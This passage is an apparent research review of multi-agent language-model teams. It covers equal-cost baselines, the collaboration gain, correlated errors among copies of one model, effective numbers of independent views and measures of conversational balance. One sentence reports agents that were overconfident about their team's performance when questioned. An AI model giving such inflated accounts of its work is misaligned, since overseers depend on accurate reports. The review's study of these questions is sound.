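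Suppose, with invented figures, that three copies of a model take a test of 100 questions. One copy answering alone uses 1,000 tokens per question and is right 90% of the time on 50 questions, 60% on another 30, and 10% on the remaining 20. When the three copies discuss each question, they use 9,000 tokens per question in total and get 70 questions right.

| Who answers | Tokens per question | Expected score |
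|---|---|---|
| One member alone | 1,000 | 65 |
| Best of the three members on this test | 1,000 | 68 |
| Majority vote of three answers | 3,000 | 69 |
| The team | 9,000 | 70 |
| One agent with the whole budget (assumed) | 9,000 | 71 |
| Majority vote of nine answers | 9,000 | 72 |
| At least one of nine answers right | 9,000 | 92 |

The team beats its average member, its best member and a vote among its members, but loses to a vote that costs the same. Voting helps on the 30 questions of medium difficulty, where a vote of nine is right 73% of the time. On the 20 hardest questions, voting makes the wrong answer almost certain because the copies share errors, and this limits how much voting can help.

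The best member's three-point lead in this example is luck, since the copies have identical ability. Researchers who pick the best member and compare it with the team on the same questions therefore overestimate the score the team has to beat. They can avoid this by choosing the member on a separate set of questions.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose a standard measure, the collaboration gain:

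Γ = team's performance / best performance of a single agent with the same total resources.

The single agent may use any strategy that doesn't involve collaboration, including repeated sampling. In the example, Γ is 70/72, or 0.97. Dividing by the score for a single answer instead would give 1.08. Fan and colleagues would credit a design feature with a real collaborative effect only if it improves performance and Γ stays reliably above 1.

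That rule is a sensible way to avoid mistaking extra computation for teamwork, but it would also reject a change that raised Γ from 0.7 to 0.9, which may be a large improvement in how the agents work together. The ratio can also mislead when scores are low. An increase from 2% to 6% gives a Γ of 3, while an increase from 90% to 98% gives 1.09, so researchers should report both scores alongside Γ.

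### What counts as equal cost

Researchers usually match a team with its members by tokens, but they don't all count the same ones. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) found that a customer-service agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Team members reread much of the same material, so matching total tokens would mainly penalise the team for duplicated prompts. Yang and Shi therefore matched the tokens that the agents wrote, including hidden reasoning. A company paying for tokens both read and written may care more about the total bill.

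Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, counted only the tokens that models use for intermediate reasoning. They capped these tokens but did not require an agent to reach the cap. This matters for the single-agent baseline because an agent with a very large cap may stop early and leave most of it unused.

### Longer reasoning, more answers or discussion?

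Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment on teams of up to 30 agents left open whether agents improved by reading one another's answers or just by having another try. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) separates the two. In one condition, agents debated for three rounds. In another, they revised their own answers for three rounds without seeing anyone else's. A single agent also got ten times the usual token limit and an instruction to work carefully and check its answer. These are the results for two models on GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with large numbers:

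| Method | Qwen: correct | Qwen: tokens | Ministral: correct | Ministral: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 25.6% | 207 | 24.7% | 760 |
| One agent, tenfold limit | 43.5% | 630 | 18.7% | 1,543 |
| Revision without contact | 61.0% | 5,396 | 48.3% | 10,707 |
| Debate | 58.8% | 18,240 | 20.7% | 23,816 |

For Qwen, revision accounts for the whole improvement, and debate scores slightly lower at more than three times the cost. For Ministral, debate erased the gain from revising alone. On a general-knowledge test, revision without contact between agents also beat debate for all three models in the study, by between 2.7 and 6 points. The single agent with the tenfold limit used only a small part of it, so its scores measure the effect of asking for more care and don't show what one agent could achieve with a debate's full budget.

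Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect discussion to add little. An agent computes its message from the text in front of it. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that the message can't contain more information about the right answer than the text did. One agent that makes perfect use of the full text should therefore do at least as well as a team that passes on summaries of it.

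Real models don't make perfect use of a long text, so the argument doesn't rule out that a team could do better. To test this, the researchers gave one agent and five team designs the same reasoning budgets on questions that require several connected facts. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and debate, the best of the team designs, averaged 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens, the gap was less than one percentage point. Debate was ahead only at 100 tokens (37.0% against 29.0%), which is too few for useful reasoning. When the researchers replaced 70% of the words in the context with random ones, a team that worked through the question in steps beat the single agent.

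In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared a majority vote of five answers from one model with six systems that automatically design agent teams. The vote usually scored higher, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The clear exception was the mathematics section of Humanity's Last Exam, where teams built on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored substantially higher than the vote.

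They also designed a team by hand for a financial puzzle, in which the solver searches 30 days of share prices to find which investor reaches a profit target first. Some agents extracted the relevant prices, others did the calculations, and ordinary code coordinated them. This team was more accurate for its cost than the vote, except with GPT-4o. Poor automatic design therefore explains some of the teams' failures.

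Debate can also outperform single agents at equal cost. *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026) reports a debate method that scored 68.2% on hard mathematics problems, while single agents that generated more chains of reasoning at similar cost scored at most 51.0%. The strongest competing method based on agreement among answers scored 64.0%, so most of the 17-point gain over single agents was possible without that debate method.

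### 260 configurations and a threshold

The studies so far mostly used questions that a model can answer in one go. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested agents on tasks that require them to act, observe the result and adjust. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, with the same tools and task prompts throughout. One model was no longer available for two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design.

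There were four team designs besides the single agent. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In centralised teams, an orchestrator handed out work and checked it. In decentralised teams, the agents debated as equals. Hybrid teams used both an orchestrator and debate. The percentages in the last two columns are changes relative to the single agent's score.

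| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +81% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9% | Independent, −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, +6% | Independent, −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +2% | Centralised, −19% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
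| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |

Teams lowered performance by 0.3% on average. They raised it most in financial analysis, where one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed operations. They lowered it most when crafting objects in Minecraft. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and finished, while teams gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, which everyone could already see, and used up their budget on messages.

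The budgets were only roughly equal, although the paper reports an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for every design. Single agents and centralised teams had almost identical success rates, but single agents achieved 67.7 successes per thousand tokens and centralised teams 21.5, so the teams must have used about three times as many tokens by that count. This advantage makes the teams' losses more convincing than their gains. The study also did not include a majority vote of independent answers, so we don't know whether the financial teams would have beaten one.

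Kim and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts performance from the model, the task and the design. On a standardised scale, the coefficient for the number of agents is 0.040, and the coefficient for that number multiplied by the single agent's score is −0.236. The two effects cancel when the single agent's standardised score is 0.040/0.236, or 0.17, which they convert to an accuracy of about 45%. Above that level, extra agents should reduce performance. In the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, they call this threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", and they report that it correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of 16 test cases.

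There are good reasons not to rely on the 45% figure. The term for the number of agents is indistinguishable from zero, and the average single-agent score in the study was about 46%. If teams make almost no difference on average, the crossover will fall near the average single-agent score on whichever benchmarks the researchers chose. The −0.236 term also stops being statistically significant once the analysis accounts for the configurations coming from only six benchmarks. The 16 test cases come from two of those six and have 20 tasks each.

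A simpler objection is that single agents in the table scored almost the same on financial analysis (34.9%) and command-line tasks (34.4%), yet every team design helped greatly with financial analysis and none helped much with command-line tasks.

### Why gains seem to shrink as agents improve

Some of the apparent decline in gains is an artefact, as Yang and Shi prove. A gain is the team's score minus the single agent's. If the single agent gets lucky, its score goes up and the gain goes down by the same amount, so the two are negatively related even when ability has no effect on what teams add. The slope that researchers observe is

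observed slope = λ × true slope − (1 − λ),

where λ is the share of the variance in single-agent scores that reflects real differences. With 20 tasks per case, an agent that is right half the time has an error of about 11 points. If agents' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, λ is 0.64, and the observed slope will be −0.36 when the true slope is zero.

To avoid this, they measured each model's ability on one set of tasks and calculated its gain on another. Their agents served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company in about 7,950 conversations. The team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that operated the database, and a policy adviser. The team could write up to four times as much as a single agent typically needed.

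The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed basic technical checks, and tied in the other one. In the main analysis, the average loss was 28 points. Two single agents scored clearly below 45%, the threshold below which teams are predicted to help, but the teams still lost by 13 and 22 points. It remained unclear whether gains decline with ability, because the interval for the estimated slope of −0.41 included zero, running from −1.51 to 0.68.

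However, this team was seriously handicapped because its orchestrator couldn't see the descriptions of the tools it was giving orders about. The database agent carried out only a quarter of the orchestrator's orders for changes exactly as written. Showing the orchestrator the descriptions raised that share to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with this change. Their results are therefore stronger evidence about this design than about customer-service teams in general.

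### When members know different things

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai et al., 2026) compares a team with increasingly strong baselines. It divides the number of tokens the team writes by the average number one independent agent writes, which gives *n*, the number of agents that could run on the same token budget. A team reaches level 1 if it beats one agent and level 2 if it also beats the majority vote of *n* agents. To reach level 3, it must solve a larger share of problems than the share solved by at least one of the *n* agents.

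That last baseline is

1 − average over questions of (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

where *p* is an agent's chance of answering a given question correctly. Nobody could achieve this score by choosing among the independent answers, however good the judge, because the right answer has to be there to be chosen. A team at level 3 must have produced right answers through what its members exchanged.

When every agent saw the whole problem, three established team methods did not beat the equal-cost vote on any of six benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, teams of four agents running Qwen3.8-27B did not even reach level 1. The results were very different on HiddenBench, where each agent has facts that the others lack.

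| What the four agents exchanged | Team correct | Cost in single agents | At least one of those agents correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages on a shared board | 37% | 8.6 | 70% |
| Two rounds of debate | 69% | 8.8 | 70% |
| Three rounds of debate, told that facts differ | 84% | 11.1 | 73% |
| Their private facts only | 96% | 6.2 | 65% |

The agents did best when they shared facts without arguments, which was also the cheapest method. In debates, some members drew conclusions from partial information, and others adopted those conclusions.

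Level 3 is an easier test here than it sounds, because each independent agent has only its own share of the facts. For a designer who can put all the facts in one prompt, the relevant baseline is a single agent with every fact and the same budget. That agent scored 94.2%, against 95.9% for the team that forwarded facts, a difference of about one task in 65. Forwarding facts therefore almost exactly made up for splitting them among the agents.

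The case for teams is stronger when there is too much for one agent to read. In a task whose answer was spread across a large collection of documents, three agents divided up the reading and a fourth combined their findings. This team got 93% right and cost as much as 4.6 single agents. When that many agents worked independently, at least one was right only 17% of the time. Agents left to organise themselves opened the same documents as each other and scored 20%.

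Self-organisation was also expensive. When each agent could read only one message but could transfer that right to another agent, copies of Qwen3.8-27B often let one member read everything. This raised their accuracy on HiddenBench from 50% to 68%, but the group cost as much as 21 independent agents. About two thirds of that cost went on negotiating and waiting. A group with the reader assigned in advance reached 86% at about half the cost. Allowing transfers made little difference to the other five models.

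The "recursive" part of the paper trains models on their own group's accepted work, without human-written answers. On tasks like those in HiddenBench, five of eight training rounds produced a better model. Over those rounds, a group of small models went from 15 points below the level 3 baseline to 23 points above it, and its cost fell from the equivalent of 13.9 agents to 7.9. The researchers used the same tasks to choose which trained models to keep, so the scores are somewhat inflated. On a planning benchmark, training also raised a single agent's accuracy from 42% to 77%, so better members account for much of the group's improvement there.

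Kim and colleagues attribute a team's gains to how weak the single agent is, while He and colleagues attribute them to how information is spread among agents. The second explanation fits more of the evidence. It accounts for the success of the financial teams, which divided up their research, and for the failure in Minecraft, where every agent could see everything. A single agent may score low because it lacks information or has too much to read, and a team can help with both. It may also score low because the reasoning is too hard for the model, in which case more copies of the model will often all get it wrong.

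### Swapping in a weaker member

In a team with specialised roles, a member's score on the whole task is a poor measure of what that member contributes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?*, studied a software team with a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester, all running Qwen Plus. To measure each member's contribution, they replaced one member at a time with a weaker model, Qwen1.5 32B, and ran each team ten times on a project with six required functions.

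A weak engineer made the project fail, although the team still wrote plenty of code. A weak member in any other role reduced the share of functions completed but did not stop the project. A weak tester made the team more efficient, because it found fewer faults and gave the engineer less to fix.

Replacing several members with weaker ones hurt the team more than the most damaging single replacement would predict. Xu and colleagues found that the effects multiply. If one replacement cuts completion to 80% of normal and another cuts it to 70%, both together should leave 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. But they added weak members in one fixed order, and completion was near zero once the engineer was among them. Only two combinations therefore really test the rule for completed work, on one project with one pair of models.

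Which role most needs a strong model also depends on how the team is organised. In Zhou and colleagues' star networks, the hub spreads its own answer, and an able hub raised the whole group's score. In Kim and colleagues' centralised web research teams, the orchestrator depends on what its workers find, and strong workers helped more than a strong orchestrator in all three model families.

### Why a high factor can go with no gain

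A strong c factor can occur without any gain from teamwork, because a loss that affects every team equally leaves the correlations between tasks unchanged. The factor helps someone choose among existing teams for work like the test battery, while the equal-cost comparison helps them decide whether to use a team at all. The team with the highest c score in a sample may still do worse than one of its members at the same cost, and a team with an advantage on one job may have none on another.

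Researchers could connect the two by calculating each team's gain on every task and checking whether the gains correlate across tasks. A positive correlation would mean that some ways of organising a team give a general benefit beyond what the models contribute. The averages that Kim and colleagues published give little sign of this. On financial analysis, the designs rank from best to worst as centralised, decentralised, hybrid and independent. In Minecraft, the order is hybrid, decentralised, centralised and independent. The rank correlation between the two orders (Kendall's τ) is zero. Kim and colleagues report strong agreement across tasks, with a τ of 0.89, which is hard to reconcile with these averages.

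Four designs are far too few to answer the question, and gains are harder to measure than scores. If a team and a baseline each answer about half of 100 questions correctly, their scores have standard errors of about 5 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 7. A study of gains would need many organisations and several runs of every baseline for a weak correlation to be informative.

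## How many independent views agents with the same weights hold

Voting among copies of one model does little to improve accuracy on the hardest questions because the copies make the same mistakes. Ten agents may therefore hold far fewer than ten independent views. Survey statisticians have a formula for estimating this number, and researchers have recently measured the correlation it uses across a wide range of language models.

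### What copies share and what can differ

Agents with shared weights have the same knowledge, because training stored it in the weights. They also share blind spots and habits, such as a usual way of breaking down a problem. If one copy has a date wrong, the others very probably do too. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, a theoretical paper, notes that agents with the same base model and prompt often share systematic errors, which can outweigh any gain from combining their answers.

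Copies of a model can still give different answers. Random sampling may lead one copy to answer "40" and another "45", and different instructions may lead one to check units while another looks for counterexamples. Sampling and instructions add no facts, but they can change how an agent uses what the model learned in training. Private documents, search results, tool outputs and memories of earlier tasks can supply facts that the weights don't contain. This is why the agents in the hidden-profile experiments gained so much from exchanging facts, even though they were copies.

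### The effective number of independent views

Suppose *n* agents each estimate a quantity. Their errors all have the same variance, σ², and any two errors correlate at ρ. The variance of their average error is

σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*.

If the errors were independent, the variance would be σ² / *n*. The effective number of independent views is the number of independent agents whose average would be as precise as the team's:

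effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) takes the formula from the statistician Leslie Kish. He used it for surveys that sample people in clusters, where five members of one household give a pollster less information than five strangers do.

With ten agents and ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. As *n* grows, it approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation it stays below 2 however many agents are added.

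| Correlation of errors | 3 agents | 10 agents | 30 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The formula assumes that all agents are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the team takes a simple average. If the correlations differ, researchers can use their average, provided the team still weights all agents equally. The formula also does not account for constant bias. If every agent overestimates everything by a factor of ten, averaging does not reduce that error, whatever ρ is.

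### Why it is only a guide for votes

For a majority vote, the formula describes how much the share of correct votes varies from question to question, but it doesn't determine how often that share exceeds one half. Two invented tests of yes-or-no questions show the difference. On each question, the copies answer independently with a fixed chance of being right.

| Test | Chance that one copy is right | Accuracy of one copy | Correlation | Accuracy of a very large vote |
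|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on half the questions, 100% on the rest | 80% | 0.25 | 100% |
| B | 40% on a fifth of the questions, 90% on the rest | 80% | 0.25 | 80% |

The effective number can't exceed 4 in either test, but the vote becomes perfect on test A and gains nothing on test B, where most copies are wrong on a fifth of the questions. Bertalanič and Fortuna's approximation for converting the effective number into a vote's accuracy gives about 93% for both. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, a very large vote fails exactly as often as shared causes push the members' accuracy below one half.

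When a question has more than two possible answers, the result of a vote also depends on which wrong answers the agents choose. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) measures this separately from ρ. The right answer can win with well under half the votes if the wrong votes are scattered, but not if they all go to the same option. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

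Average correlation also does not determine how often all the models in a group are wrong together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 missed the same 5.2% of problems, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, but Chen also proves that groups with identical accuracies and pairwise correlations can differ in how often all their members fail.

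### Correlations within one model

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, analysed 2.51 million answers to Fermi problems from 15 open-weight models. They split each error into three parts:

error = model's overall bias + model's typical error on this question + variation in this answer.

Every copy shares the first two parts of the error, and averaging can reduce only the third. The errors of two copies correlated at 0.906 across questions, so thirty copies counted as 1.10 independent agents. In practice, the median error of a team of thirty was only 1.7% lower than a single agent's.

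The correlation between the copies' errors depends on whether it is measured across questions or within a single question. Once the researchers subtracted the model's typical error on each question, the copies' remaining errors were almost uncorrelated, at between −0.010 and 0.032. The two researchers had stated in their earlier paper on the Ringelmann effect that independently sampled answers have a correlation of zero by construction. That is true of repeated draws on a single question, but judging a team's answers to a whole test requires the correlation across questions, because the copies share the model's typical error on each question.

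Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, found much the same for approve-or-reject decisions, such as whether a program is correct. They sampled each of 28 models repeatedly. The errors of two samples from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. A majority vote of three samples was hardly more accurate than a single sample.

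These values depend on the task. On 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, the typical correlation within a model was 0.76, and one model's error fell by 21.7% in teams of thirty. An effective number measured on one task doesn't apply to the other tasks in a battery.

### Different weights do not guarantee independence

Using a different model for each agent reduces shared errors, but by less than the number of models suggests.

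| Study | What was compared | More closely related agents | Less closely related agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Size of errors in Fermi estimates | Same model: 0.91 | Different models: 0.59 |
| Li and Hai | Underlying tendency to err | Same model: 0.84 | Different model families: about 0.59 |
| Chen, mixed benchmarks | Right and wrong answers | Same provider: 0.53 | Different providers: 0.46 |
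| Chen, harder benchmark | Right and wrong answers | Same provider: 0.40 | Different providers: 0.38 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because Li and Hai estimated the correlation of an unobserved tendency to err, which is usually higher than the correlation of the right and wrong answers themselves. For one set of answers, Chen obtained 0.78 for the tendency to err and 0.53 for the answers themselves. Applying the formula to votes requires the correlation of the answers.

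Chen's first comparison covered 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from nine providers. The average correlation over all pairs was 0.464, so by the formula the 15 models count as 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.464), or 2.0 independent views.

Models' errors are correlated partly because some questions are hard for every model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reduced this problem by looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did accurate models, even without such a connection. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer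 on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although neither company had disclosed a relationship between the models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone. The measure is

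(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The similarity measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gave to every option. Among 130 models, those with higher accuracy made more similar mistakes, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers. The researchers did not establish why. Similar training data, faulty questions, or faulty answer keys could produce this pattern.

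A mixed team that contains several copies of each model needs a longer version of the formula, which Bertalanič and Fortuna derive. For *g* models with *m* copies each, it becomes

effective number = *gm* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ within models + (*g* − 1)*m*ρ between models].

With the correlations from the Fermi problems, three different models count as 1.37 independent views. Using three copies of each model, for nine agents in total, raises this to only 1.42.

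Greater independence also doesn't make up for weaker members. Fortuna and Bertalanič combined their 15 models in 4,928 ways. Mixing five models of similar accuracy gave an error 6.6% lower than the average of their single-model teams, but no mixture was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. Across mixtures of five models, the team's error was almost entirely predictable from its members' average accuracy (*r* = 0.98) and hardly related to the correlation of their errors (*r* = −0.10).

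### Similar ideas in open-ended work

Creative tasks have no single correct answer, so researchers compare the models' answers instead of correlating their errors. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the metaphors fell into two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. It concluded that models are so similar that developers need to change how they train them.

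Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and argue that the evidence doesn't establish this. They found one dominant metaphor for time and many rare ones, and time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. The original study took a similarity score above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but 20–32% of pairs of answers with different ideas exceeded that score because they responded to the same prompt. Neither study collected human answers for comparison.

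Despite the criticism, the models still don't look independent. The river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the original ones that Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined. A brainstorming team of such agents would produce many duplicates. The researchers also found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety, so a designer may be able to get more ideas without training a new model.

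### Ways of making copies differ

Variety in the answers is useful for brainstorming, but for estimates and votes it can be mere noise. Suppose the error that copies share has a variance of 0.9 and the variation between their answers has a variance of 0.1. The correlation is 0.9, and ten agents count as 1.10 independent agents. If a designer makes the copies more erratic, raising the second variance to 0.9, the correlation falls to 0.5 and the effective number rises to 1.82. The team then looks more diverse but is less accurate, because the variance of its average error rises from 0.91 to 0.99.

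Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, from 0.4 to 1.0 for four models. The spread of answers within a team more than quadrupled, but the team's error changed by at most about 1%.

Giving each agent a different template for breaking down the problem worked somewhat better. It reduced a mixed team's error by 4.6% and reduced the part of the error that averaging can't remove. However, the result was no longer statistically significant after correction for testing six prompt changes. Another of the six changes had agents list factors for a calculator to multiply, which made the estimates much worse because the agents chose bad factors.

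The researchers did not test giving each agent its own search results, which is more promising for questions where the model lacks a fact. This would need care, because agents that run the same search will read the same pages. Discussion doesn't create independence either. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents counted as at most 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they revised their answers alone.

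### A game that copies cannot win by acting alike

Some tasks reward agents for acting differently from one another even if none of them knows anything the others don't. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used one such task to study whether prompts can turn copies of a model into a coordinated group. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

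Ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten. If the target is 87, ten copies that all guess 8 total 80, and if they all move to 9 they total 90. To reach 87, some must stay at 8 while others move to 9.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules and advice to search by halving the range. In the second, each agent also had a persona, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. In the third, agents had personas and were told to consider what the others might guess and adjust their own guess to complement the group.

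To look for coordination, Riedl used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A method called partial information decomposition splits the information that two agents' current guesses give about their next guesses:

total information = unique to agent 1 + unique to agent 2 + redundant + synergistic.

Information is redundant when either agent alone provides it, and synergistic when it is available only from both together. For example, if the next move depends on whether two guesses were on the same side of an equal share of the target, knowing one guess doesn't help predict the move, but knowing both does. Synergy can also mean that a team outperforms its members, but that is a different property, and a group can have a lot of synergistic information and still lose the game.

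Riedl coded each guess as high or low, calculated the synergistic part for every pair, and compared each group's median with shuffled versions of the same data. The median was significantly above the shuffled level in 37% of the plain groups, 44% of the persona groups and 18% of the groups told to consider others, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

Separate tests showed that personas made agents differ more consistently in how high they guessed or how they adjusted over time, and that the instruction to consider others increased these differences further. Three agents' current guesses helped to predict the whole group's next error only when the agents had that instruction. Riedl interprets this as alignment on the shared goal. But the third agent's guess added no information beyond the most informative pair, so much of the information was redundant.

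Riedl concludes that personas and the added instruction together produced complementary roles, but the evidence for complementarity is weaker than the evidence for stable differences. When Riedl coded guesses in three levels instead of two, only the groups told to consider others passed a strict comparison with simple halving. They were also the only groups to fail when the analysis removed time trends instead. The instruction explicitly asked for complementary guesses, so the experiment shows that agents can partly follow such a request, not that they develop roles unprompted.

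Performance did not clearly follow. The success rate of the GPT-4.1 groups did not differ significantly between conditions. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models:

| Model | Rules only | With personas | Personas and considering others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

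With about 100 groups in each cell, the gains from personas for Gemini and Qwen3 are probably real. Adding an instruction to consider others lowered the success rate for three of the four models. Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned in endless loops when 8 was too low and 9 too high, apparently because they did not account for changes in the other guesses. Riedl had to add a line to their prompt to stop this.

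For GPT-4.1, neither the choice of personas in a group nor their variety made a detectable difference. This suggests that the personas helped agents behave differently without giving them new knowledge. Different behavior is useful when agents must divide up a total, but agents with the same weights may still get the same date wrong, even if one has the persona of a quantum engineer and the other that of a novelist.

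### Counting minds in a psychometric study

Studies of human groups usually assign people to groups at random, so strong and weak members partly cancel out. If individual ability has a standard deviation of 10 points, the average ability of groups of five has a standard deviation of 10 / √5, or about 4.5. If each group instead consists of five copies of one model, and the model differs between groups, the standard deviation stays at 10 because the copies in a group have the same ability. This helps explain why single-model groups contributed most of the variance in c in Zhou and colleagues' sample.

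Counting agents also overstates how much evidence a study has about models in general. A thousand agents running on one model are many observations of that model, even if each has its own persona, just as a thousand answers from one person are many observations of that person. They can show precisely how the model behaves when agents are organised in a given way, but not whether another model would behave the same way.

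Researchers who compare teams should report the number of distinct models as well as the number of agents. For each task, they should also measure how correlated the agents' errors are before the agents exchange messages. They should report accuracy alongside this correlation, because noise alone can raise the effective number of independent views.

Shared errors can also distort scoring. Batteries often include tasks without a fixed answer, and researchers may use a language model to grade them. Goel and colleagues found that nine language model judges all gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to theirs, even after accounting for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 10 points higher on the multiple-choice version of the test. If the same judge grades several tasks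 in a battery, teams built on related models will get higher scores on all of them, and the resulting correlations between tasks will look like collective intelligence.

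## Measuring conversational balance among agents

Conversational balance is how evenly members contribute to a discussion. In a 2010 study, groups in which a few people did most of the talking had lower c scores, with a correlation of −0.41, though Rowe and colleagues could not reproduce the link in 2024. Designers of agent teams might still want to give every agent an equal say, but balance is harder to interpret among agents because copies of one model have the same knowledge from training and a program usually decides when each one speaks.

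### Why balance might help

Balanced conversation may help human groups because each person knows things the others don't, and a group can't use what a silent member knows. When agents are copies of one model with the same context, the group loses no facts if one stays silent, because any of the others could supply them. Balance can bring out private knowledge among agents only when their contexts differ, for example when each has read different documents.

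Equal speaking also keeps a confident or senior person from dominating. Agents have no seniority unless a prompt gives it to them, but an agent that speaks early can steer the others because they read its answer before writing their own. Evidence on whether this matters is mixed. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent debate political topics in all six possible speaking orders. All three leaned further right at first when the Republican opened and further left when the Democrat did, but the difference had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks. In *CalBench* (2026), where agents negotiate meeting times, the first speaker often anchored the discussion by proposing times or ruling them out. Yet first speakers had almost the same excess cost as later ones (1.84 and 1.86), and speaking first mainly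 affected privacy.

The order in which an agent reads answers can also affect the outcome. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues rearranged viewpoints that agents had written independently, and the ones placed later had more influence. Researchers should therefore randomise both the speaking order and the order in which each agent sees the others' answers.

Balanced participation may also be a sign that everyone in a human group is engaged. It is not clearly such a sign among agents, because an agent writes whenever the program calls it. Asking agents about their teamwork is no substitute. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025) questioned agents before and after a task and found them overconfident about their team's performance (*Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*).

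### Why counting turns fails

If every agent speaks once per round, all agents take the same number of turns, so the variance in turns is zero. Because this is true of both good and bad teams, the variance can't explain any difference between them. Even when agents choose when to speak, a count of turns doesn't measure what they say.

The variance in turns also depends on the length of the discussion. Three members with 5, 10 and 15 turns have a variance of 17, while 10, 20 and 30 turns give 67, although each member's share of the turns is the same. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) uses this variance for groups of three people. This measure is reasonable if the discussions are similar in length, because people decide for themselves when to speak.

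Zhou and colleagues could not measure balance by counting turns, because each of their agents answered once per round. They used the variance in the number of links per agent instead. This variance is 1.44 for every star network of five agents, although the choice of hub strongly affected c. In a complete network, where every agent is linked to every other, the variance is always zero, even if one agent writes ten times as much as another.

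Their measure of a team's effort has the same problem. It multiplies the number of rounds by the number of links, so its value is fixed before the conversation starts. Both measures describe how the researchers set up the team, which may well affect performance, but they don't describe the conversation.

### What to measure instead

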